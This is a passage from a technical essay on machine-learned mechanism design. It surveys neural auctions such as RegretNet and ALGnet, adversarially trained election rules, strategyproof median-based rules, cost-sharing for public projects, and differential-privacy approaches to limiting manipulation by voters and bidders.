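*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) took the first approach with a system called RegretNet. Each bidder reports a value for every item. One network outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item. Another charges each bidder a fraction of the value she reported for what she gets, so an honest bidder never pays more than her expected value. The goal is to maximise revenue while ensuring that no bidder gains by misreporting.

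Let $R(\theta)$ be the average revenue from honest bids and $g_i(\theta)$ the average misreporting gain of bidder $i$. Training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -R(\theta) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i g_i(\theta)\Big)^2$$

The numbers $\lambda_i$ and $\rho$ set how heavily the loss penalises manipulability. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Draw 128 profiles of true values.
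2. For each bidder in each profile, start from a trial misreport and improve it in 25 small steps. Each step follows the direction in which her utility rises fastest, while everyone else's report stays honest.
3. Estimate her gain as the utility from the final misreport minus the utility from honesty.
4. Hold the misreports fixed and adjust $\theta$ by one step to reduce $L$.
5. After every 100 batches, raise each $\lambda_i$ by $\rho$ times the gain that bidder $i$ still has.

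The penalty thus keeps growing until the gains are close to zero. Dütting and colleagues also raised $\rho$ at regular intervals.

In this search, only one bidder lies at a time. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) explains why this can be enough. Any lie the other bidders might tell is also the honest report of bidders with different values, so the training distribution already covers it. If every profile can occur and the average gain from lying is exactly zero, the auction is strategyproof, but a small positive average does not guarantee this.

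With one bidder and two items, each worth between 0 and 1, RegretNet earned 0.554, slightly more than the 0.550 earned by the best strategyproof auction. It could exceed that optimum only because it was not perfectly strategyproof, though bidders' measured average gain from misreporting their values was below 0.001. With two bidders and two items, where the best auction is unknown, RegretNet earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best earlier design that Dütting and colleagues tested. Training took less than 13 hours for their largest auctions, which had five bidders and ten items.

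The same method can handle other constraints. *ProportionNet* (Kuo, Curry and colleagues, 2020) added a second penalty for unfair allocations, such as showing a job advertisement to a man much more often than to an equally qualified woman.

### What changes without payments

Payments make it possible to combine high revenue with a gain near zero, because the auction can charge people in a way that makes honesty pay. An election has no such tool. With three or more candidates and unrestricted rankings, a gain of exactly zero leaves only the rules that Gibbard's theorems allow, such as dictatorships and random draws of one ballot. If $\lambda$ kept rising, as it does in RegretNet, it would push a voting rule towards them. The designer has to stop earlier, either by fixing the weight on the gain or by setting a limit on how much gain to tolerate:

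$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_u\Big[W\big(f_\theta(u), u\big) - \lambda \sum_i \text{gain}_i(\theta, u)\Big]$$

Even in auctions, the starting values of $\lambda_i$ and $\rho$ affect how RegretNet trades revenue against bidders' gain from misreporting, as *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) notes.

*A Survey of Online Auction Mechanism Design Using Deep Learning Approaches* (2021) describes an extension of the penalty to facility location, in which a group decides where to build something that everyone wants nearby. For one facility on a line, choosing the median of people's favourite points is strategyproof, so the penalty can lead to a sensible rule. There is no comparable rule for elections with unrestricted preferences.

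The search for misreports also has to change when voters submit rankings. RegretNet can raise a bid slightly and test whether the bidder's utility rises, but rankings can't be adjusted in arbitrarily small steps. If there are few candidates, the learner can try every ballot and compute exactly how much a voter could gain by misreporting.

Penalizing voters' gains from false ballots also misses part of the harm. In the five-voter election, one false ballot gained each of the three A-supporters 0.1 but lowered total welfare by 1.7. So a rule that lets voters gain only a little from false ballots can still lose a lot of welfare when they cast them. To account for that loss, the designer has to compute the welfare of the outcome that strategic ballots produce.

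### Training a strategy network alongside the rule

RegretNet searches for misreports separately in every profile. ALGnet, the system in *Auction learning as a two-player game* (2020), instead trains a *strategy network* that takes a profile and outputs a misreport for each bidder. The strategy network gets several updates for every update of the auction, to keep up as the auction changes. Early in training, the program often restarts the strategy network from scratch, which is not essential but made training faster.

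*Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) points out that the game between the two networks is not zero-sum, so the bidders can gain without the auctioneer losing an equal amount. In elections, a misreport can even raise total welfare.

ALGnet uses the false bids only to estimate the misreporting gain and still computes revenue from honest bids. In an election, the strategy network's ballots can count towards the result. Training then alternates between the two networks:

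1. Draw the utilities of a simulated electorate and decide which voters are strategic.
2. Let the strategy network cast the strategic voters' ballots, while the others report honestly.
3. Hold the rule fixed and adjust the strategy network to raise each strategic voter's own expected utility.
4. Hold the strategy network fixed and adjust the rule to raise expected welfare, measured by everyone's true utilities.

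Step 4 treats the current ballots as fixed, so it adjusts the rule to the voters' latest strategy but ignores how they will respond to the change. A designer who has to commit to a rule needs one that accounts for that response. The designer can test this by freezing the rule after training and letting new strategic voters learn to exploit it.

### A rule that represents the election as a graph

Li, Shah and Giusti ran this test in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*. They represent an election as a graph with a node for every voter and every candidate. A line connects each voter to each candidate and is labeled with the voter's score for that candidate. In each of four rounds, every node updates its own list of numbers using information from the nodes it is connected to. Each candidate node then produces one number, and softmax turns these numbers into a lottery over the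 candidates.

All voter nodes use the same weights, and so do all candidate nodes. The rule is therefore anonymous and neutral whatever the weights are, and it accepts any number of voters and candidates. DeepSets, by contrast, works only for the number of candidates its inputs and outputs allow.

Before adding strategic voters, Li and colleagues trained the network to imitate known rules on elections with up to 50 voters and 10 candidates. They then tested it on larger simulated elections and on survey data collected in Grenoble, France, during the 2017 presidential election. The table shows the share of elections in which the network picked the right winner.

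| Rule imitated | 100 voters, 20 candidates (simulated) | 50 voters, 5 candidates (Grenoble) |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plurality | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Copeland | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Minimax | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.49 | 0.95 |

The single transferable vote is the same as instant runoff when there is one winner. With 20 candidates, finding the winner can take 18 eliminations, which is probably too many for a network with four rounds of updates. The perfect score for Borda is less impressive than it looks, because the network received each ranking as a list of Borda scores and only had to add them up.

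DeepSets networks did much worse in this comparison, matching Borda in fewer than half of elections with 75 voters and 10 candidates. But Li and colleagues trained on only 100,000 elections. In Anil and Bao's study, DeepSets networks trained on about 200 times as many and imitated Borda far better. So the result suggests that DeepSets networks need more data than the graph network, not that they cannot learn the rule.

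Li and colleagues also trained the network directly on welfare, measured by the sum, product or minimum of utilities. When the network received only rankings, this produced higher welfare on all three measures than training it to imitate the best winner. When it received the true utilities, the two methods did equally well, because the network could calculate the best winner from its input.

### Adding the strategic voters

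In the experiments with strategic voters, each ballot is a list of scores, so voters can exaggerate their preferences as well as reorder candidates. Suppose four honest voters score X at 0.6 and Y at 0.5, while a fifth voter values X at 0.4 and Y at 0.6. A rule that adds up the scores elects X by 2.8 to 2.6 if the fifth voter is honest. If the fifth voter instead reports 0 for X and 1 for Y, Y wins by 3 to 2.4, and true welfare falls from 2.8 to 2.6. A rule that counts only which candidate each ballot scores higher would elect X by 4 to 1 in both cases. But it would also ignore honest differences in how strongly people feel, so a welfare-maximising designer may want a rule between these two.

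In the experiments, each voter had a 20% chance of being strategic. Li and colleagues limited the ballots, for example by fixing the range of the scores or their total, so that nobody could gain influence just by reporting larger numbers. If $p_c$ is the probability that candidate $c$ wins, the loss for strategic voter $i$ is

$$L_i = -\sum_c p_c(b_i, b_{-i})\, u_i(c)$$

where $b_i$ is her ballot and $b_{-i}$ the other ballots.

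All strategic voters share one strategy network, so training could reduce one voter's loss by making her opponents cast ballots that help her, even though she doesn't control their ballots. Li and colleagues therefore block the gradient of her loss through every ballot except her own, so that her loss changes the network only through its effect on her own ballot.

The strategic voters had one of three kinds of information. In the *private* setting, each voter knew only her own utilities. In the *public* setting, she saw everyone's. In the *results* setting, she learned what the outcome would be if everyone voted honestly.

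For each setting, Li and colleagues compared three procedures:

- They trained a rule on honest ballots, froze it, and trained a strategy network against it.
- They started from the same honest-trained rule and then trained it jointly with a strategy network.
- They took the rule produced by joint training, froze it, and trained a strategy network against it.

Strategic voting lowered welfare on all three measures. The table compares the jointly trained rule with the frozen rule trained only on honest ballots.

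| What strategic voters know | While the rule keeps adapting | After the rule is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Their own utilities | Higher welfare | Consistently higher welfare |
| Everyone's utilities | Higher welfare | Higher welfare in 6 of 9 cases |
| The honest result | Stable, high welfare | Not robust |

Each of the nine cases pairs a welfare measure with a data set. Li and colleagues plot these results over the course of training but do not state how much welfare each procedure saved.

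Joint training clearly helped against poorly informed voters. Its success in the middle column is weaker evidence because the rule could respond to each new strategy, which Li and colleagues compare to a designer who may adjust the rule after every election. Voters who know the rule before they vote face a frozen rule, and joint training only partly protected against them.

The results setting is also realistic, since an opinion poll can give voters a fair idea of who would win. Minimax would be a useful baseline because it resisted manipulation by voters with this information in experiments by Holliday and colleagues. Those experiments, however, used ranked ballots and a single strategic voter. Li and colleagues compared learned rules only with one another, so their experiments don't show whether adversarial training protects voters better than adopting Minimax would.

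### How strong were the simulated voters?

When a strategy network fails to exploit a rule, the rule may be robust, or the network may be too weak to find the right lies. Results from the public setting, where voters know everyone's utilities, suggest that weakness played a part. These voters have enough information to work out the honest result, so in principle they can do anything that voters who are simply told the result can do. Yet the frozen rules held up better against the voters who knew the utilities, most likely because the strategy network could not make full use of the utilities it was given.

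*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading a weak search can be by retesting three published auction systems with a stronger search for misreports. One system, RegretFormer, is from *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*. The table shows average gains from misreporting with three bidders and ten items. The search column gives the number of starting points and the number of improvement steps from each.

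| System | Original search | Gain reported | Gain found by You and colleagues | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 × 2,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 300 × 300 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 1 × 1,000 | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

Under RegretFormer, bidders could gain at least 70 times as much by lying as had been reported. It also earned the most revenue, probably because it was so far from strategyproof. The original RegretNet figure held up because Dütting and colleagues had searched for profitable lies far more thoroughly in the final test than during training.

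You et al. obtained their figures by choosing better starting points. For each item, their program tries 1,000 possible bids while keeping the bidder's other bids honest. It then uses the best of these bids, separately and together, as starting points for the usual small steps. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, this took 1.2 hours and found a gain as large as the one found by a 217-hour brute-force search.

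The first stage alone can show that an estimate is too low. In the auction with three bidders and ten items, changing one bid at a time gave an average gain of 0.0022 against ALGnet, while the original search, which could change every bid, had found only 0.0016.

More training data would not fix this problem. Dütting and colleagues prove that, with enough training profiles, a low average gain from the best possible misreport on those profiles implies a low average gain on new ones. A weak search does not measure that gain. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) adds that even a stronger search can leave a rule overfitted to the kinds of misreport included in the search.

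Li and colleagues mainly measured welfare, which makes it harder to tell how much voters could still gain by lying under the trained rule. Welfare can be high even when that gain is large, since a profitable lie may do little harm to others. Estimating the misreporting gain would require freezing the rule and searching thoroughly over each voter's possible ballots.

### Rare profiles and groups of voters

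Even when the average gain from misreporting is estimated accurately, a few profiles can have much larger gains. In Curry and colleagues' auctions with two items, the average gain was usually around 0.01, but the gain reached about 0.1 in a few profiles. A bidder who recognises such a profile still has a reason to misreport.

Random tests can miss the worst cases. Guo (2023), in *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied groups deciding whether to pay for a shared project, such as a bridge. His payment scheme is strategyproof by design, and a neural network sets how much of the money to refund. He measured the share of the best possible total utility that the group keeps in the worst profile. For one rule with ten people, the lowest share in 10,000 random profiles was 0.765, but an exact search found a profile in which it was 0.685.

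Neither training method tests for groups of voters who lie together. In a plurality election where X has 10 votes, Y has 8 and Z has 4, and Z's supporters prefer Y to X, no single voter can get a better result by lying. The misreporting gain is therefore zero, and RegretNet's penalty would be too. But if three of Z's supporters switch to Y, Y wins by 11 to 10.

Li and colleagues trained many strategic voters at once, but each voter tried to raise only her own utility. The blocked gradients prevented voters from learning from the joint benefit of changing several ballots. The voters might still happen to adopt strategies that work well together.

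They also tested only one expected share of strategic voters, 20%, citing limited computing power. A rule tuned to that share could do worse at 5%, where it might give too little weight to strong honest preferences, or at 60%, where most ballots may be exaggerated.

### Certifying a trained network

Curry and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the gain from misreporting, instead of searching for misreports and hoping to find the best one. Their networks are made of units that output a weighted sum of their inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. An *integer program* represents each unit with a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. For one bidder in one profile, a solver then finds the bid that gives the bidder the highest utility and proves that no other bid does better.

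The method required changes to RegretNet. The solver cannot represent softmax exactly, so Curry and colleagues replaced it with a similar piecewise-linear function. They made a comparable change to the function that sets payments.

On average, the usual step-by-step search found only about 60% to 80% of the certified gain. In one auction with two bidders and two items, it estimated the gain at 0.009, while the certified average was 0.014. These networks were still close to strategyproof, but not as close as the usual search had indicated.

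Certification is slow, taking about 14 seconds per profile for that auction and 161 seconds for a simpler network with two bidders and three items. Adding items makes the problem harder because the solver has more bids to vary. Adding bidders matters less because only one of them lies. The tests stopped at three bidders and three items, but RegretNet can handle ten items.

Guo's search also covers all profiles, and he adds the worst ones it finds to the training data. But his integer program needs a separate variable for each unit and each person, so it only works for tiny networks. For four people, a network with five hidden units came within 0.0001 of the theoretical limit on the worst-case share. Training and checking one network typically took an hour.

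The graph network for elections would need changes before it could be certified this way, because it uses softmax and other operations that are not piecewise linear. Ranked ballots make the problem easier when there are few candidates. With 50 voters and six candidates, a program can compute exactly how much each voter could gain by misreporting in one profile by running the rule at most 36,000 times. Checking every pair of voters who might misreport together would take up to 635 million runs, again for only one profile.

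## Learning only among rules that cannot be manipulated

Training against simulated voters makes a rule harder to exploit, but voters can usually still gain something by misreporting, and measuring how much takes a thorough search. A designer can avoid both problems by using data only to choose from a family of strategyproof rules, under which nobody can gain from a false report.

The family still has to contain good rules. If people can hold any ranking, it contains only dictatorships, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but better families exist when preferences have more structure.

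### The average and the median

Suppose three people must agree on a budget, and their ideal amounts are 30, 40 and 50. A person has *single-peaked preferences* if she has one ideal point and likes an outcome less the further it lies from that point in either direction. She may rank outcomes on opposite sides of that point either way, so the person whose ideal is 40 may prefer 30 to 50 or 50 to 30.

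The average of the three amounts is 40. If the person who wants 30 reports 0 instead, the average falls to 30, the amount she wants. The median is also 40, but it stays at 40 when she reports 0.

To see that the median is strategyproof, let $m$ be the median when everyone is honest. Someone whose ideal point is $m$ has nothing to gain by lying. Someone whose ideal point is below $m$ can change the median only by reporting a number above $m$, which can only move the median further from her ideal. The same argument applies in reverse to people above $m$. Groups cannot gain either, because moving the median in either direction requires a false report from somebody who doesn't want it to move that way.

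With an odd number of people, the median also minimises the total distance between the outcome and people's ideal points, since any move away from it takes the outcome further from more than half of them. A designer who cares only about total distance therefore has nothing to learn from data. Data become useful when the designer has another goal or must choose several outcomes.

### Fixed votes as parameters

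In 1980 Hervé Moulin showed how to build many more strategyproof rules from the median. The designer adds fixed votes to the reports and takes the median of all the votes. For ideal points of 30, 40 and 50, two fixed votes at 0 give a median of 30, two at 100 give 50, and fixed votes at 20 and 35 give 35. The proof above still works because it holds whatever the other votes are. Moulin also proved a converse, that if a rule for $n$ people is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences, is anonymous and depends only on ideal points, then it is the median of the $n$ reports and at most $n+1$ fixed votes. These rules, and versions that treat people differently, are called *generalised medians*.

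A learner can fit the positions of the fixed votes. Suppose two people have ideal points spread evenly and independently between 0 and 100, and the designer wants to keep the less satisfied person as close to the outcome as possible. The midpoint between them is best and leaves each 16.7 away on average, but people can manipulate it because it is an average. A median with one fixed vote at 0 always picks the lower ideal point, which leaves the other person 33.3 away on average. The best position for the fixed vote is 50, which cuts the larger distance to 25 on average. If the ideal points were spread between 0 and 60 instead, the best position would be 30, and a learner could find it from past profiles.

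The midpoint's average of 16.7, compared with 25 for the generalised median, assumes that people report honestly even though they can gain by lying. Suppose instead that both people report strategically and their reports must lie between 0 and 100. With ideal points of 20 and 90, they report 0 and 100, and the outcome is 50. With ideal points of 20 and 40, they report 0 and 80, and the outcome is 40. The outcome always equals the median of the two ideal points and 50, so the larger distance again averages 25. The generalised median therefore does as well as the midpoint does when people are strategic, and it gives them no reason to hide their ideal points.

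Sometimes the group wants an accurate estimate instead of a compromise. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) cites Francis Galton's report of about 800 visitors to a fair who guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if somebody can move the group's estimate towards her own by misreporting. They show that the average is manipulable but that *quantile rules*, including the median, are not. A quantile rule lists the reports in ascending order and picks the one at a fixed position, such as 70% of the way up.

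The quantile's position is a single parameter that a learner can fit. If 70% of a panel's past estimates were too low, the 0.7-quantile is a natural correction. Dietrich and List note that a quantile rule calibrated to offset such a bias outperforms the median. This result assumes that estimates are independent given the truth, which is unlikely for experts who share evidence. Panel members could also game the calibration by understating their early estimates to raise the quantile used later.

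*Automated Mechanism Design without Money via Machine Learning* (Narasimhan, Agarwal and Parkes, 2016) presents a method that searches a family of strategyproof rules for the one that most closely imitates a target rule, which may itself be manipulable. The rules in the family resemble classifiers that score every possible outcome and pick the highest, so the method can adapt a standard way of training classifiers. The paper applies it to choosing a single outcome when preferences are single-peaked.

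### Several facilities

Choosing several outcomes is much harder. Suppose three people live at 0, 40 and 70 on a street, and a town will open two libraries. Each person cares only about the distance to the nearest one. The total distance is lowest with one library at 0 and the other anywhere from 40 to 70. The town breaks ties towards the lower number, so it opens them at 0 and 40, for a total of 30. If the person at 70 claims to live at 90, the same rule puts the libraries at 0 and 90. She is now 20 from a library instead of 30, but the person at 40 is 40 from one, and the true total doubles to 60.

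A town could instead open the libraries at the lowest and highest reported addresses. Here those are 0 and 70, the total is again 30, and nobody gains by lying. More generally, the designer can place each facility with its own generalised median. A false report can never bring any facility closer to the person who makes it, so it cannot bring the nearest one closer.

With two facilities and $n$ people, the best deterministic strategyproof rule can, in the worst case, produce a total distance $n-2$ times the lowest possible. With more than two facilities, this ratio is unbounded for any such rule that is anonymous. Golowich, Narasimhan and Parkes, in *Deep Learning for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2018), therefore minimised the expected distance over a distribution of ideal points.

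If the designer gives up anonymity, a generalised median for ideal points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ has a parameter $a_S$ for every set $S$ of people:

$$f(x) = \min_{S}\; \max\Big\{a_S,\; \max_{i \in S} x_i\Big\}$$

For three people on a scale from 0 to 100, let $a_S$ be 0 for sets of two or three people and 100 for smaller sets. The formula then takes the higher report in each pair and picks the lowest of these, which is the median. Twenty people would require over a million parameters. Golowich and colleagues nevertheless proved that, when people's ideal points are independent, the number of examples needed for $K$ facilities grows only polynomially, in proportion to

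$$\frac{n^2\,(K^2 \log^2 K + n^2)}{\epsilon^2}$$

up to a logarithmic factor.

Their system, MoulinNet, uses a small network to compute $a_S$ from a list of who is in $S$. The network is designed so that $a_S$ never rises when $S$ grows. After sorting the reports, the program has to check only $n$ of the sets. Each facility has its own network, and the resulting rule is strategyproof whatever the weights are.

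The table shows the average distance from five people to their nearest facility on a line of length 1. A *percentile rule* sorts the reported locations and puts each facility at the one with a fixed rank. The penalised network is a version of RegretNet without payments.

| Facilities | Best percentile rule | MoulinNet | Penalised network | Lowest possible, if reports are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
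| 1 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.0833 | 0.0837 | 0.0833 | 0.0708 |
| 3 | 0.0335 | 0.0353 | 0.0376 | 0.0278 |
| 4 | 0.0171 | 0.0188 | 0.0177 | 0.0083 |

Requiring strategyproofness does not increase the average distance with one facility. It adds about 18% with two facilities and doubles the distance with four. These increases are upper estimates, because the last column assumes that people are honest under a rule they can manipulate.

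MoulinNet's family of rules includes every percentile rule, but it never beat the best one, so the shortfall comes from training. The penalised network did no better, and with four facilities it left a misreporting gain of 0.0024, which is 14% of the average distance. Golowich and colleagues found the flexible network most useful when some people's distances counted more than others' or when ideal points were correlated. In the basic problem, a designer could do as well by trying a few percentiles.

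### Paying for a shared project

Families of strategyproof rules also exist for groups that decide whether to fund something together. Suppose four neighbours value a swimming pool at 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and it costs 1 to build. The *equal-share rule* first offers each of them a share of 1/4. The last neighbour refuses and permanently loses access. The rule then offers the other three a share of 1/3 each. The third neighbour refuses, and the remaining two accept shares of 1/2 each.

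No neighbour gains by lying about her value. If she refuses a share she can afford, she gets nothing, and if she accepts a share above her value, she loses money. Shares also never fall when people leave, so she gains nothing by holding out for a lower one.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanism Design for Public Projects via Neural Networks*, trained networks to set unequal shares. Each network takes a list of who is still taking part and outputs each person's share, using softmax to make the shares add up to 1. The design allows a share to fall when somebody leaves, so training penalises this, and the rule is strategyproof only if the penalty reaches zero for every group. With ten people there are 1,023 possible groups, so a program could check them all.

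Acceptance is a yes-or-no decision, which gives training no slope to follow. Wang and colleagues solved this by singling out one person at a time. Let $c$ be the share she faces and $F(c)$ the probability that her value is below it. An ordinary program, separate from the network, computes how many people would use the project if she accepts ($O_1$) and if she refuses ($O_0$). Training then maximises

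$$(1 - F(c))\,O_1 + F(c)\,O_0$$

which changes smoothly with $c$. The networks also began by imitating a rule designed by hand, which often worked better than starting from random weights.

The possible gain depends on how people's values vary. When ten people's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equal-share rule serves 8.92 people on average, and Wang and colleagues calculated that no rule of this type can serve more than 8.99. But if each person values the project at either 0 or 1, with equal probability, equal shares serve half the group. Another strategyproof rule asks people one at a time, in a fixed order, to pay the whole cost. Once somebody agrees, everybody later in the order gets in free. Wang and colleagues put the expected number served at $n-2$, but it is closer to $n-1$, because on average only about one person refuses before somebody accepts.

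The improvement comes from treating people unequally. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that the equal-share rule is the only strategyproof and voluntary rule that treats people with equal values alike. A network that beats it must therefore charge some people more because of their identity or place in the queue. When the goal was welfare and the group had five people, the best rule that training found was the equal-share rule.

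The restriction does far more harm when nobody can be excluded from using the project, as with a street light. Wang (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design for Public Project Problem*, describes the simplest rule, under which everyone pays an equal share or the group cancels the project, so one person who values the project below her share can stop it. With many people and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group builds only about 37% of the time, although the project is nearly always worth its cost. Unequal shares help more if people fall into two groups. In an example from Wang and colleagues, five people's values cluster around 0.1 and 0.9, and choosing the best fixed shares raises the chance of building from about 7% to 29%.

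In these rules, the share a person faces depends only on what the others report. *A General Statistical Framework for Designing Strategy-Proof Assignment Mechanisms* (Narasimhan and Parkes, 2016) uses the same idea to assign items to people. The learner fits prices that a person's own report cannot influence, and these prices can be virtual if no money changes hands. Two people may then want the same item, so a further step adjusts the rule to make every assignment feasible while keeping it strategyproof.

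### Using a prediction as extra votes

A designer may have a model that predicts the best outcome but not want to rely on it. *Mechanism Design Augmented with Output Advice* (Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Vlachos, 2024) studies strategyproof rules that take such a prediction as advice. One such rule, by Agrawal and colleagues, adds copies of the predicted location to the locations people report and takes the median. With $n$ people, it adds $\lambda n$ copies, rounded down, where $\lambda$ is a confidence parameter between 0 and 1. If the prediction doesn't depend on the current reports, the copies act as fixed votes, so the rule stays strategyproof.

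On a line, such votes cannot reduce the total distance, because the plain median already minimises it. They can help on a map, where the rule takes the median of each coordinate separately. Suppose one person lives at (−1, 0), ten at (0, 1) and nine at (1, 0), and the rule takes the lower of the two middle values in each coordinate. The medians put the facility at (0, 0), where nobody lives. The table shows what happens when the designer adds ten copies of a prediction ($\lambda = 0.5$).

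| Prediction | Facility | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 20.0 |
| (0, 1), the best location | (0, 1) | 14.1 |
| (100, 100) | (1, 1) | 21.2 |

A good prediction removes the whole loss here, and an absurd one does little harm because real people still hold most of the votes. In the worst case, the rule's total distance is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\lambda^2+2}}{1+\lambda} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\sqrt{2\lambda^2+2}}{1-\lambda}$$

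times the lowest possible, where the first limit applies if the prediction is right and the second whatever it is. Without advice, both are 1.41. At $\lambda = 0.5$ they are 1.05 and 3.16, and at $\lambda = 0.9$ they are 1.001 and 19. Heavy reliance on a prediction therefore buys very little extra accuracy for a large increase in risk.

Real predictions are rarely perfect or useless. Christodoulou and colleagues measure a prediction's quality by $\hat\rho$, people's total distance to the predicted location divided by the smallest possible total distance, and prove that the rule's ratio is also at most $\sqrt{2}\,\hat\rho$. The distance between the predicted and the best location would be a poorer measure. If slightly more than half of a large group lives at 0 and the rest at 1, the best location is 0, and predictions of −1 and 1 are equally far from it. But choosing −1 nearly triples the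 total distance, while choosing 1 barely increases it.

Advice can also work without single-peaked preferences. To allocate houses, Christodoulou and colleagues start from a recommended allocation and treat each person as the owner of the house it gives her. Each person points to the owner of her favourite house. When the pointing forms a loop, everyone in it takes her favourite house and leaves, and the rest repeat the procedure with the remaining houses. This is strategyproof, and nobody ends up with a house she likes less than the recommended one, so total welfare is at least as high as under the recommended allocation.

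### Limiting each person's influence

A designer who accepts a small misreporting gain can handle any kind of preferences by giving each person little influence over the result. *Differential privacy*, a standard from data protection, makes this precise. A lottery rule $f$ satisfies it at level $\varepsilon$ if, for any two profiles $P$ and $P'$ that differ in one person's report and any candidate $c$,

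$$\Pr[f(P) = c] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[f(P') = c]$$

A misreport can therefore multiply a person's expected utility by at most $e^\varepsilon$. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, her gain is at most $e^\varepsilon - 1$, which is less than $2\varepsilon$ for $\varepsilon$ below 1. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) builds on this bound, which comes from earlier work by Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar.

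McSherry and Talwar's *exponential mechanism* meets the standard by giving each candidate a probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon W(c)/2}$, where $W(c)$ is the candidate's total reported utility. With $n$ voters and $m$ candidates, the average utility it achieves falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{4}{n\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{n\varepsilon m}{2}\Big)$$

provided that $n\varepsilon m$ is large enough. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the gain from lying but increases this shortfall. With ten candidates and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit on the shortfall is 0.25 for 10,000 voters and 0.004 for a million.

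Small groups get almost nothing from this approach. In the five-voter election from the first section, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives A, B and C probabilities of 33%, 36% and 30%. Expected welfare is 3.01, compared with 2.9 for picking a candidate blindly and 3 for Borda after one misreport. A voter can gain at most 0.105 by misreporting, which is no better than the 0.1 that each A-supporter could gain under Borda. With 1,000 voters in the same proportions, however, the mechanism elects B almost every time.

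Nissim and colleagues object that keeping the gain from lying small gives voters little reason to be honest. Under the exponential mechanism, a voter does almost equally well with any report, true or false. A false report can even be slightly better for the voter than an honest one whatever the others do, and if everyone misreports this way, the result can be poor.

Their remedy is to occasionally use a second procedure in which lying can hurt the liar. Suppose a government can fund two of three retraining programmes, and each person then joins the funded programme she prefers. The government usually picks the pair with the exponential mechanism. With a small probability, it instead picks a pair at random and assigns each person to whichever of the two she ranked higher, so a false ranking can leave her in the wrong programme. If the random procedure is used often enough that the expected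 loss from lying exceeds the possible gain of $2\varepsilon$ under the exponential mechanism, honesty is strictly best. The loss in average welfare is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of people.

This works only if people make an individual choice after the collective one, and the government can take that individual choice away from anyone who lied. Everyone in a city gets the same mayor, so the government has nothing to take away from a voter who lied about their preferences among the candidates.

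Differential privacy can also protect the choice of a rule. As the first section showed, people can game a learner's data even when every rule it considers is strategyproof. If the learner picks the rule with the exponential mechanism, changing one person's data changes the probability of each rule by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. The protection is weaker against groups, because $k$ people acting together can change these probabilities by a factor of up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

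### When preferences are not single-peaked

The guarantee for medians depends on an assumption about people's preferences that their reports cannot confirm. Suppose the person who wants a budget of 50 wants it for a bridge that costs exactly 50. Any smaller sum would be wasted, so she would rather spend 30 than 40. If she honestly reports 50, the median is 40, but if she reports 30, the median is 30, which she prefers. People report only their ideal points, so neither the designer nor the learner would notice the manipulation.

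Connected decisions cause a different problem, even if preferences on each one are single-peaked. Dietrich and List give the example of three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output:

| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | Total output (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
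| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |

Each expert's third number is the product of the other two, but the third median isn't the product of the other two medians, since 106 thousand times 26 million is 2,756 billion. Dietrich and List prove that when a constraint links three or more issues in this way, no non-manipulable rule can at once accept every consistent set of estimates, always return a consistent result, treat people alike and remain neutral between two competing sets of estimates.

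They suggest two partial solutions. First, the medians are consistent if, for any two experts, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's on every issue, because the same expert then gives the median on every issue. These three experts don't meet that condition. The second solution is to take medians only for output per worker and the number of workers, then multiply them. No expert can bring either median closer to her own estimate by misreporting it, but an expert who cares about total output can still manipulate the product. Expert 1 believes total output should be 2,900 billion. If she reports 27.36 million workers instead of her real estimate of 25 million, her false figure becomes the median, and the group's estimate of total output rises from 2,756 billion to 2,900 billion.

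## When strategic reports become the training data

Even under a strategyproof rule, a person can lie today to get a better decision tomorrow if the designer uses today's reports to adjust the rule.

Suppose two people set a shared budget every year, and their ideal amounts are 20 and 40. The budget is the median of their two reports and one fixed vote, so neither can get a budget they prefer that year by lying. The designer sets each year's fixed vote at the average of the previous year's reports. If both are always honest, the fixed vote and the budget are both 30.

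Now the person who wants 40 starts reporting 60. Her lie doesn't change the first budget, which is still 30, the middle of 20, 30 and 60. But the next fixed vote is 40, and from then on the budget is the 40 she wants. The other person can respond by reporting 0, which brings the fixed vote and the budget back to 30. Both then lie every year, and neither does better than if both had been honest.

In general, a person who looks one round ahead cares about

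$$u_i\big(f_{\theta_t}(r_i, r_{-i})\big) + \delta\, u_i\big(\text{next outcome under } f_{\theta_{t+1}}\big)$$

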